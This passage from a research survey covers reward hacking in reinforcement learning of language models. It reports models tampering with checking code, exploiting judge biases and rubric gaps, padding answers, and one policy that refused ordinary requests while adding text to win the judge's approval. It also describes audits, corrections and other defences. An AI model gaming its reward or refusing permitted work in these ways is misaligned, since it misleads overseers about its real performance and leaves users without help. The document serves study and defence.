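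Wu and Tang then varied how much reward the models could earn from honest work. Given easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never returned to tampering, while Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer, did return. Next they capped the number of correct rollouts that could contribute to each update, at values from 50 down to 10. The lower the cap, the sooner tampering took over in both models. This is the most direct evidence that rewards for honest work and for tampering compete, because the cap changed the reward for honest work without changing the loophole.

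*CATCH* (2026), by Wang, Jia and colleagues, is a testbed of coding tasks with built-in loopholes. According to Lyu and colleagues, it reaches a similar conclusion, that the model's initial propensity to hack and the difficulty of earning the real reward both affect when hacking emerges.

A policy can also be close to hacking without any sign of it in its rollouts. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) directly probes checkpoints during training for a learned precursor of hacking. Some checkpoints that hacked in under 5% of rollouts scored high on the probe, and 20 steps later they hacked in 37%. Others that already hacked in 15% to 30% of rollouts scored low, and they reached only 25%.

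Chance limits how accurate any such forecast can be. Deng and colleagues trained each of eight setups ten times and used five of the runs to predict the median onset of the other five. The average error was 23.5%. Their simulator, which they fitted to ten runs of the smaller model, predicted the larger model's onsets with an average error of 11.3%. One of the eight setups had an error of zero in both tests, probably because none of its runs reached the onset, in which case the study records the last step as the onset. Without that setup, the average errors are 26.9% and 12.9%.

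### How a little bad data can raise propensity

A developer can accidentally plant patterns like the ones Lyu and colleagues planted deliberately. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies an arithmetic puzzle in a coding format. The model must combine given numbers to reach a target, but it can also earn the reward by altering the problem or the code that checks the solution. A separate check, hidden from the model, records whether the solution is really correct.

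They first trained eight open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, directly by reinforcement learning. Two learned to hack and the other six got better at the puzzle. Next they collected about 16,000 worked answers from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, and kept the 15,599 that passed the alterable check, as developers commonly do. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, were hacks that o4-mini had written without being asked to cheat.

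After supervised fine-tuning on this data, the models still almost never hacked. Reinforcement learning then led several of them to hack within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B peaked at hacking rates of 80% to 90% during training, while Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20% and Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the hacks from the data and repeated the training with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacking stayed near zero, so those few examples caused the hacking in that model.

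They attribute the differences between models to size, architecture and earlier training, without separating the effects of each. The same data may not make every model equally likely to produce the hack. Even in Lyu and colleagues' runs, patterns that made up 1% of the examples appeared in only about 0.4% to 0.7% of the policy's answers. Measuring how often each fine-tuned model tried the hack, and how often it worked, might have explained more than the amount of hack data used in fine-tuning.

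Another test suggests that the share of hacks in the fine-tuning data matters. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three 3-billion-parameter models on 2,000 examples, with hacks making up 5%, 10% or 20% of them. All three models started hacking earlier when the share was higher. Llama-3.2-3B eventually reached a hacking rate of about 80% at every share, although it had stayed below 20% after fine-tuning on the original data. The other two models also had a lower final rate at 5% than at the higher shares. A model's resistance to hacking at one share is therefore little assurance that it will resist at a slightly higher one.

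The data also influenced which loophole the models used. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked almost only by changing the check. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to hack without any examples, always altered the problem. Both models could use either loophole. The models also differ in size, but the result fits the idea that a policy exploits whatever it already tends to produce.

Models that are equally able to find exploits can differ in how readily they use them. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports on about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Qwen3 models learned to hack very slowly in reinforcement learning unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on half of the exploit types. When asked to look for exploits, both models found about 35% of the other half.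 When not asked, GPT-OSS still used them in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied judges that score answers against lists of criteria. Two of the biases planted in these judges never led to hacking. The paper suggests that the relevant behaviour was too rare in those settings and that the model might have found it with longer training.

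### Why better search also finds false successes

The methods that help a policy find rare correct answers can also help it find rare wrong answers that the judge accepts. Suppose a judge accepts every correct answer and 60% of the answers that follow one exploitable pattern, and rejects everything else. The formula for a pattern's push also applies to correct answers, whose acceptance rate is 100%.

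| Policy | Correct answers | Patterned answers | Push towards correct answers | Push towards the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1% | 1% | 0.010 | 0.006 |
| Weak, with broader sampling | 5% | 5% | 0.046 | 0.026 |
| More capable | 20% | 1% | 0.159 | 0.004 |
| Strong | 70% | 1% | 0.206 | −0.001 |

If broader sampling makes both kinds of answer five times as common, both pushes grow by a factor of about 4.5 and their ratio hardly changes. The policy escapes the stall sooner but is no more likely to learn the task instead of the trick. A higher rate of correct answers does change the ratio, and when 70% of answers are correct, the push towards the pattern becomes negative. A bonus for unusual answers could shift the ratio either way, depending on whether it brings out mostly new solutions or mostly new tricks.

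Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a general condition under which exploits, the wrong answers a judge passes, grow as a share of all passes. They assume exact gradients and a judge that never rejects a correct answer. For the simplest policy, which has one adjustable score each for correct answers, exploits and rejected answers, the condition is that exploits already outnumber correct answers. Otherwise, their share shrinks.

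A neural network can break this rule because its answers share parameters. Moya and colleagues show that exploits can grow from even a small proportion of answers if the parameter changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones favour exploits even more. They call this leakage.

The balance can also differ from one problem to the next. Suppose a policy solves half of its problems every time, never solves the other half, and exploits the judge on 1% of all its answers. Exploits are rare on average, but every pass on the unsolved problems is an exploit, and the policy can learn a habit there that spreads to the other problems. This may be what happened to Khalifa and colleagues' models, some of which stopped solving puzzles they had been able to solve. The hacks in their training data came from puzzles that o4-mini had failed to solve. Deng and colleagues also found, using a simulator,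 that hacks on some problems raised the hacking rate elsewhere much more than hacks on other problems did, and the problems with the largest effect weren't simply those with the most hacks.

A more capable starting policy earns more rewards by doing the task properly, but it may also be better at making an exploit work, so studies of model size have found different results. In Khalifa and colleagues' runs with 1.2% contamination, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had the highest hacking rates. But the researchers trained only a small set of added parameters in these models, and all the parameters in the smaller ones, so size isn't the only difference.

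*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found the opposite trend in models that handle images and text. Hacking became less common as the models grew from 2 to 32 billion parameters, but the largest model still hacked 11.9% of the time under the better of two reward designs. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger policies improved more, as measured by a panel of stronger judges. But at all three sizes, the panel rejected about 39% of newly awarded credit at first, and that share rose by about 25 percentage points during training.

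## What changes when the judge grades open-ended answers?

A medical explanation or a short story has no single correct answer, so developers often give the judge a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria written for that specific prompt. The judge marks each criterion, and the trainer combines the marks into one reward. Partial credit helps learning start, but it also lets the policy earn reward when the judge wrongly marks a single criterion as met. If the rubric leaves out something important, a poor answer can earn reward even when the judge marks every criterion correctly.

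### How a rubric produces a reward

*Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a short rubric for grading answers to a request to introduce reinforcement learning. An answer gets 6 points for explaining the agent, the environment and the reward, and 3 points for a complete step-by-step structure. It loses 7 points if it confuses the environment with the reward. The reward is the total divided by 9, the maximum score.

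| Answer | Points | Rubric reward | One verdict for the whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key elements, clear structure | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Key elements, poor structure | 6 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Clear structure, key elements missing | 3 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Key elements, poor structure, confuses the two | −1 | −0.11 | 0 |

Partial credit matters more with longer rubrics. Suppose a rubric has ten equal criteria and the policy meets each one half the time, independently of the others. It then meets all ten about once in 1,000 answers, so a judge that passes only perfect answers gives a training signal in fewer than 1% of groups of eight answers. If the judge instead scored answers by the number of criteria met, scores would almost always differ within a group.

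Each criterion also gives the judge another chance to be wrong. If it accepts 5% of unmet criteria at random, an answer that meets none of the ten has a 40% chance of earning some reward. A mistake on one criterion adds only a tenth of the full reward, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the eight answers in a group would otherwise have tied, the wrongly credited answer therefore gets the same advantage as the only passing answer in a group graded pass/fail.

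The number of verdicts also grows. In Zhou and colleagues' medical runs, rubrics averaged 11.5 criteria, so each training step required 5,888 verdicts, and judging took up about half the time. Many of these verdicts are difficult. Gupta and Joshi report that 18 judges had balanced accuracies between 56% and 85% on the harder half of a set of disputed rubric items, where guessing would give 50%.

### Credit for criteria the answer does not meet

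*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compares a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Each judge provided the rewards for training two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, one on medical questions and one on science questions. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the same answers against the same rubrics, but its marks were not used in training. The study counts credit given by the training judge as wrong only if all three panel models reject it, so it probably misses some wrong credits.

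Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the policy had newly gained credit. Under the weak judge, the share of these new credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

A random mistake that appears at one check but not at the one before also counts as a new credit, so the starting figure of 39% does not mean that the policy was already exploiting the judge. The rise is more informative, although part of it could come from the policy running out of real improvements. HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, provides better evidence of harm. The policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 with the weak judge and then lost a quarter of its gain, whereas with the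 strong judge it kept nearly all of its gain to the end. Each result comes from a single run.

The wrong credits, 53,447 in all, fall into three groups of similar size:

- The criterion asked for several things and the answer contained only some of them (36%).
- The judge credited a point that the answer never stated, or stated without the required support (35%).
- The judge accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of the specific claim (29%).

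A developer can write a rule to reject a lone brace or the words "Thought process:", but these mistakes involve the meaning of answers that look like real attempts. The strong judge made about one-seventh as many of them, in nearly the same proportions.

Tests before training barely predicted how differently the two judges would perform. On medical criteria marked by human experts, the weak judge scored 76.3 out of 100 and the strong one 80.2, on a measure that gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria. The three panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9, so by this measure the panel was hardly more accurate than the strong training judge. Its main advantage was that the policy had never trained against it. Similarly, two of the judges tested by Zhou and colleagues agreed equally well with human experts, but the policies trained with them scored 48.9 and 56.6 on HealthBench.

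### Correct marks on an incomplete rubric

A more accurate judge still rewards poor answers if the rubric doesn't penalise their faults. Suppose a rubric for a question about headaches gives points for mentioning dehydration, tension and migraine. An answer that mentions all three but also recommends a dangerous drug dose earns full marks. Each mark is correct, but the total is a reward error because the designer wanted safe advice. Fixing it requires changing the rubric.

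*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* looks for this problem in the medical run with the strong judge. The three panel models compared the trained policy's answers with the starting model's. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they didn't.

About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% rewarded it for being factually right or avoiding a fault. Training raised the share of criteria for containing something that the policy met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share it met for correctness and avoiding faults fell slightly. Its answers became 2.8 times as long. On a seven-point scale, the panel models rated them 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance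 and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

The 78.4% figure depends partly on how the researchers defined quality. For the comparison without the rubric, they told the models to count false claims and to rank a short, accurate answer above a longer one with several errors. No humans made this comparison, and doctors or patients might have judged the longer answers less harshly. But a preference for brevity would not explain the lower marks for factual correctness.

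The same policy's HealthBench score rose during training. This seems to contradict the panel, but HealthBench is not a neutral test here because about three-quarters of its rubric weight also rewards answers for what they contain.

### Rubrics as guidance for exploration

A rubric can also help the policy find good answers. Zhou and colleagues put some of the criteria into the prompt during generation. In each group of eight rollouts, one gets the whole rubric, one gets none of it, and the other six get varying amounts. The trainer withdraws this help about a fifth of the way through training. The update always treats each answer as a response to the plain prompt, so the policy learns to write such answers without the criteria. The method resembles the hints in POPE, but it needs a list of criteria instead of a written solution.

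On HealthBench, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 23.4 to 52.0 with rubric rewards alone, and to 56.4 with the guidance as well. When the model was given the full rubric for every rollout throughout training, it scored only 36.8, probably because it came to depend on being given the criteria.

The guided policy also wrote more answers that the starting model would have been unlikely to produce. For 321 test answers, the average token was more than twice as likely under the trained policy as under the starting model, compared with 45 answers after training with rubric rewards alone. Such answers are not necessarily better. The guided policy's score on MedQA, a multiple-choice test of medical knowledge, rose only from 61.8 to 63.5, so most of the HealthBench gain probably came from how it wrote its answers and what it included.

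Zhou and colleagues then deliberately damaged the rubrics and repeated the training. The table gives the average HealthBench scores of three runs, all graded with the original rubrics.

| Rubric used in training | Rubric reward only | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.0 | 56.4 |
| Contradictory criteria added | 46.8 | 49.3 |
| Vague criteria added | 43.7 | 49.8 |
| Half of the criteria removed | 43.2 | 48.1 |
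| High and low points swapped | 8.4 | 11.9 |
| Plus and minus signs reversed | 4.3 | 8.2 |

The policies still made about 70% to 75% of the original gain when half of the criteria were missing, but they ended far below the starting score of 23.4 when the points were swapped or reversed. Gupta and Joshi compare this difference to the effect of random judge errors, where a small positive J slows learning and a negative J reverses it. The guidance made little difference when the rubrics were reversed, because it described criteria that the reward then penalized the policy for meeting.

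The result for missing criteria is only partly reassuring, because Zhou and colleagues removed criteria at random, so the remaining half still covered the same kinds of quality as the full list. In the study with the panel, the gaps were systematic, since the rubrics barely covered errors and padding. When nothing in a rubric penalizes added material, a policy can earn more reward by adding it, an incentive that random deletion doesn't create.

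The damage also barely showed on MedQA, where the model trained with reversed signs and no guidance scored 61.2, almost the same as before training. It had kept its medical knowledge but no longer gave answers that met the original criteria.

### Which biases the policy exploits

Real judges have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* introduces CHERRL, a test environment that adds one known bias at a time. One judge scores the answer with the rubric. Another checks only for the feature that this bias favors and adds 0.5 to the reward if the feature is present. The four features were particular words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself, and a fixed layout.

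The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on HealthBench and on a set of instruction-following prompts. They counted hacking as having begun once two measures had both passed a threshold: the gap between the biased and clean rewards, and the share of high-scoring answers with the planted feature. Six of the eight runs reached that point.

| Planted bias | Task | Onset (step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
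| Blessings | HealthBench | 68 | 1.02 |
| Particular words | HealthBench | 91 | 0.91 |
| Particular words | Instructions | 116 | 1.09 |
| Fixed layout | Instructions | 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio measures how closely the feature went with good answers during the first 60 steps. It is the odds that an answer with a clean score above 0.5 had the feature, divided by the odds for the other answers. Self-praise had a ratio of 0.53, so its odds were about half as high in good answers as in the others. Hacking tended to start later when this ratio was lower. The paper's explanation is that when a feature goes with good answers, learning the task also makes the feature more common, as happened with some of Egashira and colleagues' phrases.

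Six runs are too few to measure how much this matters. The run with the highest ratio had only the third-earliest onset. The paper attributes the lack of hacking in two runs to rarity, which could also have delayed self-praise.

The policies took longest to exploit the self-praise bias, but it gave the worst results on both a test of instruction following and HealthBench. On the instruction-following test, the policy trained with this bias scored 23.7, compared with 33.3 after training without a planted bias and 31.7 before any training. On HealthBench, the corresponding scores were 36.1, 47.4 and 42.8.

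After the onset, how fast a bias spread depended more on how easily the model could produce the feature than on the size of the bonus. The fixed layout took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers, and changing the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0 made almost no difference. When asked directly for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the fixed layout correctly only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other three.

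### When the evaluating judge is fooled too

The standard way to study over-optimised reward models comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. A "gold" judge labels the data used to train a second judge. A policy trains against the second judge, and the gold judge then scores the policy's answers. They found that the training reward keeps rising while the gold score starts to fall. More recent work has found that the gold score can keep rising even when the answers have become useless.

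*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-OSS-120B as the gold judge and fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its scores from 0 to 9. Some of these smaller judges gave a score directly, while others learned from the gold judge's written reasoning and reasoned before scoring.

All the policies trained with direct judges followed the older pattern, and a larger judge only delayed the fall. Giving a 14-billion-parameter direct judge rubrics written by the gold judge raised its agreement with the gold judge from 87.8 to 89.7, but the policies still exploited it. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge had slightly lower agreement, at 89.3, but policies trained with it earned high scores from the gold judge. Those scores rose steeply after roughly 700 to 1,000 steps.

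Liu and colleagues read more than 100 answers from a policy that looked successful on a graph. The policy, which was trained with a smaller reasoning judge, was refusing ordinary requests and adding text to get the judge to accept the refusals as correct. The gold judge still failed to detect this behavior after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target it.

GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training, also gave the policy undeservedly high scores. It is the judge for Arena-Hard-V2, a widely used benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. On the creative-writing part, this 8-billion-parameter Llama policy scored 89.6%, slightly above the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Policies trained from two other starting models scored lower on that part.

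The gold judge's reasoning seems to have been part of the cause. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without that reasoning, the policies exploited those judges but did not fool the gold judge. A judge that learns to reason like the gold judge may also learn its weaknesses, so the same answers fool both. This doesn't explain why GPT-4.1 made the same mistake. Its mistake suggests that some weaknesses are common to many models.

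A panel of judges can also miss errors when its members share the same weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the errors of nine leading judges overlapped so much that together they were worth about two independent votes. The three models that checked the medical answers may also have missed some of the same false credits, as the medical study acknowledges.

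## How can training be kept on course with an imperfect judge?

A developer can find many of a judge's mistakes before training by running the judge on the starting policy's answers. The right remedy depends on the kind of mistake, since a method that handles random errors may do nothing about a phrase the judge always accepts.

Gupta and Joshi found that researchers had tested almost every remedy against only one kind of error. Only seven of the studies they surveyed tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

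### Auditing the judge before training

The audit begins with a sample of answers from the starting policy. Lyu and colleagues drew 16 answers to each of 250 problems. Those 4,000 answers are about 5% of what one of their training runs generates. A trusted checker or a person marks the answers, which gives the true success rate. The judge then marks the same answers, with the same prompt and settings as in training. Comparing the two sets of marks gives the judge's error rates on answers this policy writes.

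Suppose 1% of the 4,000 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 2% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. It then accepts 36 correct answers and about 79 wrong ones. A person can read all 79 wrong answers and may notice a pattern nobody thought to test.

Now suppose an empty pattern makes up 0.1% of the policy's answers, and the judge accepts it 60% of the time. The sample would contain about four examples, and the judge would accept two or three of them. There is a 9% chance that it would accept none, in which case the audit would probably miss the problem. Even with four examples, the pattern's true share of the policy's answers could be anywhere from about 0.03% to 0.26%. The acceptance rate is easier to measure, because the developer can submit the same string as the answer to hundreds of other problems.

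With 256 rollouts per step, the pattern's exposure is 256 × 0.001 × 0.6, or about 0.15 rewards per step. That is one reward every six or seven steps. The number means little until we compare it with the rewards for correct answers:

| True success rate | Correct answers rewarded per step | Patterned answers rewarded per step | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.6% | 38 | 0.15 | 250 to 1 |
| 1% | 2.3 | 0.15 | 15 to 1 |
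| 0.1% | 0.23 | 0.15 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 0.01% | 0.023 | 0.15 | 1 to 7 |

The top row uses the original model's success rate on the hard problems in Lyu and colleagues' study. The judge and the pattern are the same in every row, but in the bottom row the policy gets far more reward from the pattern than from solving problems.

An exposure of 0.15 is well below that study's threshold of 1.92, but in Prime Intellect's runs, which used a different setup, a pattern spread at a far lower exposure. Even in the original setup, the threshold wasn't exact. When Lyu and colleagues applied it to three further judges, it correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur in eight of nine runs. The exception was a run with an exposure of 2.74 and no exploitation. The audit is therefore better for ranking a judge's flaws than for declaring a judge safe.

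The developer should also look at each prompt separately. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined groups of programs in which at least one passed the tests. In 12% to 14% of these groups, every passing program was wrong, so only wrong programs had a positive advantage. An exploratory analysis traced most of these errors to the starting model. Of the 11 recurring wrong outputs, 9 were at least as common among the starting model's false passes as among the trained models', so an audit before training could have found them.

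### Cleaning the data first

Some errors are easiest to remove before reinforcement learning begins. Gupta and Joshi report that they predicted where the weak tests would reward wrong code by auditing 16 samples per programming task, and that repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of those false passes.

Fine-tuning data needs a similar check. A developer who keeps every worked answer that passes the training check also keeps any that passed by exploiting it. In Khalifa and colleagues' puzzle experiment, removing the few exploits from the data kept hacking near zero in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

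Filtering by true reward required marking about 16,000 answers once, far fewer than the verdicts in a typical training run. But filtering can't remove a habit the model already has, and two models in that study learned to hack without any examples.

### Correcting for known error rates

If the judge's errors are random and the developer knows their rates, the trainer can adjust for them. Cai and colleagues developed two such corrections. The backward correction replaces each reward with

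corrected reward = (reward − false-positive rate) / J

where J is again 1 minus both error rates. With a false-positive rate of 2% and a false-negative rate of 10%, J is 0.88. A pass becomes 1.11 and a fail becomes −0.02. Wrong answers then average exactly 0 and correct answers exactly 1, as they would with a perfect judge.

The average is right, but individual rewards become noisier as J shrinks. If the error rates are 50% and 40%, J is 0.1, so a pass becomes 5 and a fail becomes −5. Overestimating the rates has a similar effect.

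In GRPO, the correction has no effect if it is made before computing advantages, because subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation cancels it. Cai and colleagues therefore put the corrected values directly into the policy update. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) derives a related correction that is exact on average for Dr. GRPO but only approximate for GRPO, because the standard deviation also depends on the noise.

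The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate. It weights each pass by that rate, here 0.1, and each fail by that rate minus 1, here −0.9. Correct answers then average 0 and wrong ones −0.88, so the gap between them is again J. When Cai and colleagues deliberately supplied wrong estimates of the rates, the forward correction was more stable than the backward one.

It could still be a poor choice when successes are very rare. Nearly every rollout would then have a weight of −0.9, so training would mostly push the policy away from whatever it had just written. The experiments don't show whether this is a problem, since the four starting models averaged between 12.6% and 45.2% on the mathematics tests.

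Both corrections worked in a test where the false-negative rate was 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others. Without correction, training lowered a Qwen model's average score from 20.3 to 17.6. Training raised the score to 31.2 with the backward correction and to 31.9 with the forward correction. J was positive for every format, so the earlier theory predicts slower learning and doesn't explain the decline without correction. Egashira and colleagues describe the correction as effectively a change in learning rate, which may account for part of the benefit.

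Neither correction addresses a pattern that the judge accepts unusually often. If the overall false-positive rate is 2% but the judge accepts the empty pattern 60% of the time, the backward correction gives that pattern an average reward of (0.60 − 0.02)/0.88, or 0.66. The uncorrected reward was 0.60, so the correction slightly increases the exploit's reward.

Wrong answer keys cause a similar failure when they match the model's typical mistakes. A constant error rate can't represent a key that rewards one particular wrong answer. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed on such keys even when it was given the true noise rates, and that only rechecking the keys worked.

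### A second check on rejected answers

When correct answers are rare, wrongly rejecting one may remove the only learning signal in its group of answers. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for wrongly rejected answers among 226,000 that a widely used rule-based checker had rejected. Two large language models agreed that 38.5% of the 226,000 were correct. A hand check of 200 of those found only one that was wrong.

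They then followed the training of two Qwen models on hard problems. At one early stage, the rule-based checker found no correct rollout for 50% of the prompts, while the language models acting as judges found none for 35%. So for 15% of the prompts, the checker rejected every rollout even though at least one was correct.

TinyV is a 1.5-billion-parameter model that rechecks only the answers the rules reject. It added 6% to the training cost and raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score by 2.8 points. Qwen2.5-7B gained a similar amount, but mostly on a new test of questions whose answers are hard to verify with rules, where its score rose from 58.6 to 68.7. Its average on the other three tests rose by only 0.2 points.

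Cai and colleagues used the same small model in a different way and found much less benefit from rechecking alone. They trained four models and averaged the scores on six mathematics tests:

| Reward | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 20.3 | 45.2 | 12.6 | 25.2 |
| Rules only | 31.6 | 50.8 | 15.9 | 41.1 |
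| Language-model judge only | 27.0 | 49.6 | 8.7 | 29.6 |
| Rules, with rejections rechecked | 30.1 | 51.2 | 14.1 | 39.3 |
| Recheck used for forward correction | 33.7 | 53.2 | 17.3 | 43.1 |

Rechecking alone did worse than the rules for three of the four models. In the last row, the trainer used the rechecked answers to estimate the false-negative rate for the forward correction, and all four models did better than with the rules.

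Differences in the training questions may explain the disagreement. Xu and colleagues chose 5,000 questions on which the rules had rejected correct answers. Cai and colleagues used DeepScaleR, whose answers Xu and colleagues describe as easy to verify. On such questions, a second check can recover few wrongly rejected answers, but it can still accept wrong answers.

This risk grows as success becomes rarer. Suppose 10 of 1,000 rollouts are correct and the rules reject four of those. The second check is then applied to those four and the 990 wrong answers. If it accepts 1% of the wrong ones, it adds about ten false passes to recover at most four correct answers. Gupta and Joshi note that TinyV's own false-positive rate is unreported, so we can't tell how its actual trade-off compares with this example.

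Replacing the judge with a more accurate one has also had mixed results. The discriminative judge xVerify is much more accurate than the rule-based checker Math-Verify, but Gupta and Joshi report that using it as the reward improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, replacing a 4-billion-parameter judge with a 30-billion-parameter one raised the best validation reward from 0.704 to 0.871. The survey cites a study in which judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse than it was at the start, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Accuracy seems to matter most when the judge is poor, and improving a good judge further may help little unless it removes the mistakes that the policy can exploit.

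### A step-level judge for groups that all fail

A step-level judge scores each step of a solution, so it can give a training signal even when every final answer is wrong. But the policy may learn to write steps that score well without leading to a correct answer. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) limits this risk by using the step-level judge only when a final-answer checker rejects every rollout in a group.

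With the step-level judge, each step's credit is its own score plus the scores of all later steps. Scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 become credits of 1.8, 0.9 and 0.1. The trainer then compares these credits across all steps in the group, so different parts of one answer can have different advantages. Adding positive scores could favour longer solutions. The first step of a ten-step answer that scores 0.5 throughout gets a credit of 5, while the first step of a three-step answer that scores 0.9 throughout gets 2.7.

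Agrawal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with and without this restriction, which they call a gate. These are the averages over six mathematics tests:

| Training signal | Average score |
|---|---|
| Final-answer checker, GRPO | 24.8 |
| Final-answer checker, Dr. GRPO | 26.6 |
| Step-level judge, one combined score per answer | 10.0 |
| The same, with the gate | 26.7 |
| Step-level judge, credit for each step | 21.7 |
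| The same, with the gate (VeriGate) | 27.8 |

The gate made the largest difference. It even stopped the crude method of multiplying all the step scores into one reward from ruining the model, as it had without the gate. VeriGate scored 3.0 points higher than ordinary GRPO, and 1.6 points higher with a 7-billion-parameter model. The paper's headline gains of about 20% and 12% are averages of the percentage changes on each test, so a few extra correct answers on a small, difficult test raise them a lot.

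On the hardest problems, a set of prompts that still had no correct rollouts after one pass of GRPO training, the success rate stayed close to zero with both VeriGate and GRPO. VeriGate's answers did score better with a second step-level judge that was not used in training, which suggests some improvement in reasoning.

The step-level judge also has the most influence where it is least reliable. Its scores matched correctness reasonably well on an easier test but poorly on DAPO-Math, where the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on 83% of prompts. The gate would make the step-level judge's scores decisive on nearly all of those prompts.

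VeriGate's gate relies on a trustworthy final-answer checker. If a learned judge did the checking, one false pass in a group of failures would turn off the step-level judge and make the falsely accepted answer the only one with a positive advantage.

### Mixing in a trusted checker

If a perfect checker exists but is impractical to use at every training step, a developer can use it for some of them. Egashira and colleagues tried this in their arithmetic runs, alternating between a perfect checker and one with planted errors. In runs that plateaued with the faulty checker alone, using the perfect checker on every tenth step was enough that learning was only delayed. In runs that collapsed with the faulty checker alone, the same schedule only slightly slowed the decline, and preventing collapse took the perfect checker on every second step.

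At their batch size, the two schedules need 12,800 and 64,000 trusted verdicts over 500 steps. The first might be affordable with a strong model as the trusted checker, but the second would require trusted verdicts for half of all training.

In most of these runs, the policy still learned to include the trigger in nearly every answer, but it combined the trigger with correct reasoning because such answers passed both checkers. The flawed checker then accepted every answer and gave no training signal, so further progress came from the steps with the perfect checker. This protects accuracy but leaves an unnecessary trigger in the answers.

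The policy in these experiments started with a success rate of about 20%. If it had almost never succeeded, the perfect checker would have failed every answer in most groups, and those groups would have provided no training signal. Only the steps that used the flawed checker would then have changed the policy much, so mixing would probably have been a weaker defence.

### Retraining the judge on its mistakes

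A developer who finds a set of exploits can fine-tune the judge to reject them. Gupta and Joshi report that *AdvJudge-Zero* tested this in reinforcement learning, using short strings found by searching the judge's likely outputs. Over ten runs, fine-tuning the judge cut the average number of false positives from 655 to 42 and the median from 168 to 40. It also prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused across two datasets.

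A fresh search still found strings that the retrained judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. The policy may move to another weakness, as it may after a single pattern is blocked. Zhao and colleagues trained a judge to reject truncated answers, after which it accepted empty openers only 0.1% of the time, but they tested this defence only on fixed answers.

Neither study repeatedly retrains the judge on new answers from the policy, and Gupta and Joshi's survey lists no test of this among its remedies. It would make sense to try it, since the survey cites a step-level judge that lost accuracy as reinforcement learning went on because its parameters stayed fixed. Each retrained judge would need its own audit, because Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge was more accurate but also easier to exploit.

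Training can also penalise exploits detected in the policy's internal activations. Wu and Tang identified a direction in these activations that tracked the model's use of shortcuts, and reduced the advantage of rollouts that scored high on it. Gupta and Joshi report that this lowered Phi-4-mini's hacking rate from 99.9% to 24.9% and raised its success rate from 1.2% to 12.0%. Suppressing the direction only during generation left the hacking rate at 72.3%. The method needs access to the model's internals, and was tested on one kind of exploit.

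### KL penalties and stopping early

A KL penalty can limit the growth of a rare exploit, but it limits rare correct answers just as much. In the idealised case without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, a penalty weight of 0.25 lets an exploit the judge always accepts grow from 0.1% of answers to only about 5%, if nothing else earns a reward. The same limit applies to correct answers that start at 0.1%, while those that start at 20% can reach 93%.

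The penalty is therefore a better safeguard once the policy succeeds fairly often. There is little direct evidence about how well it works against an exploitable judge. Lyu and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, so their exposure figures don't show how much the penalty would have delayed exploitation.

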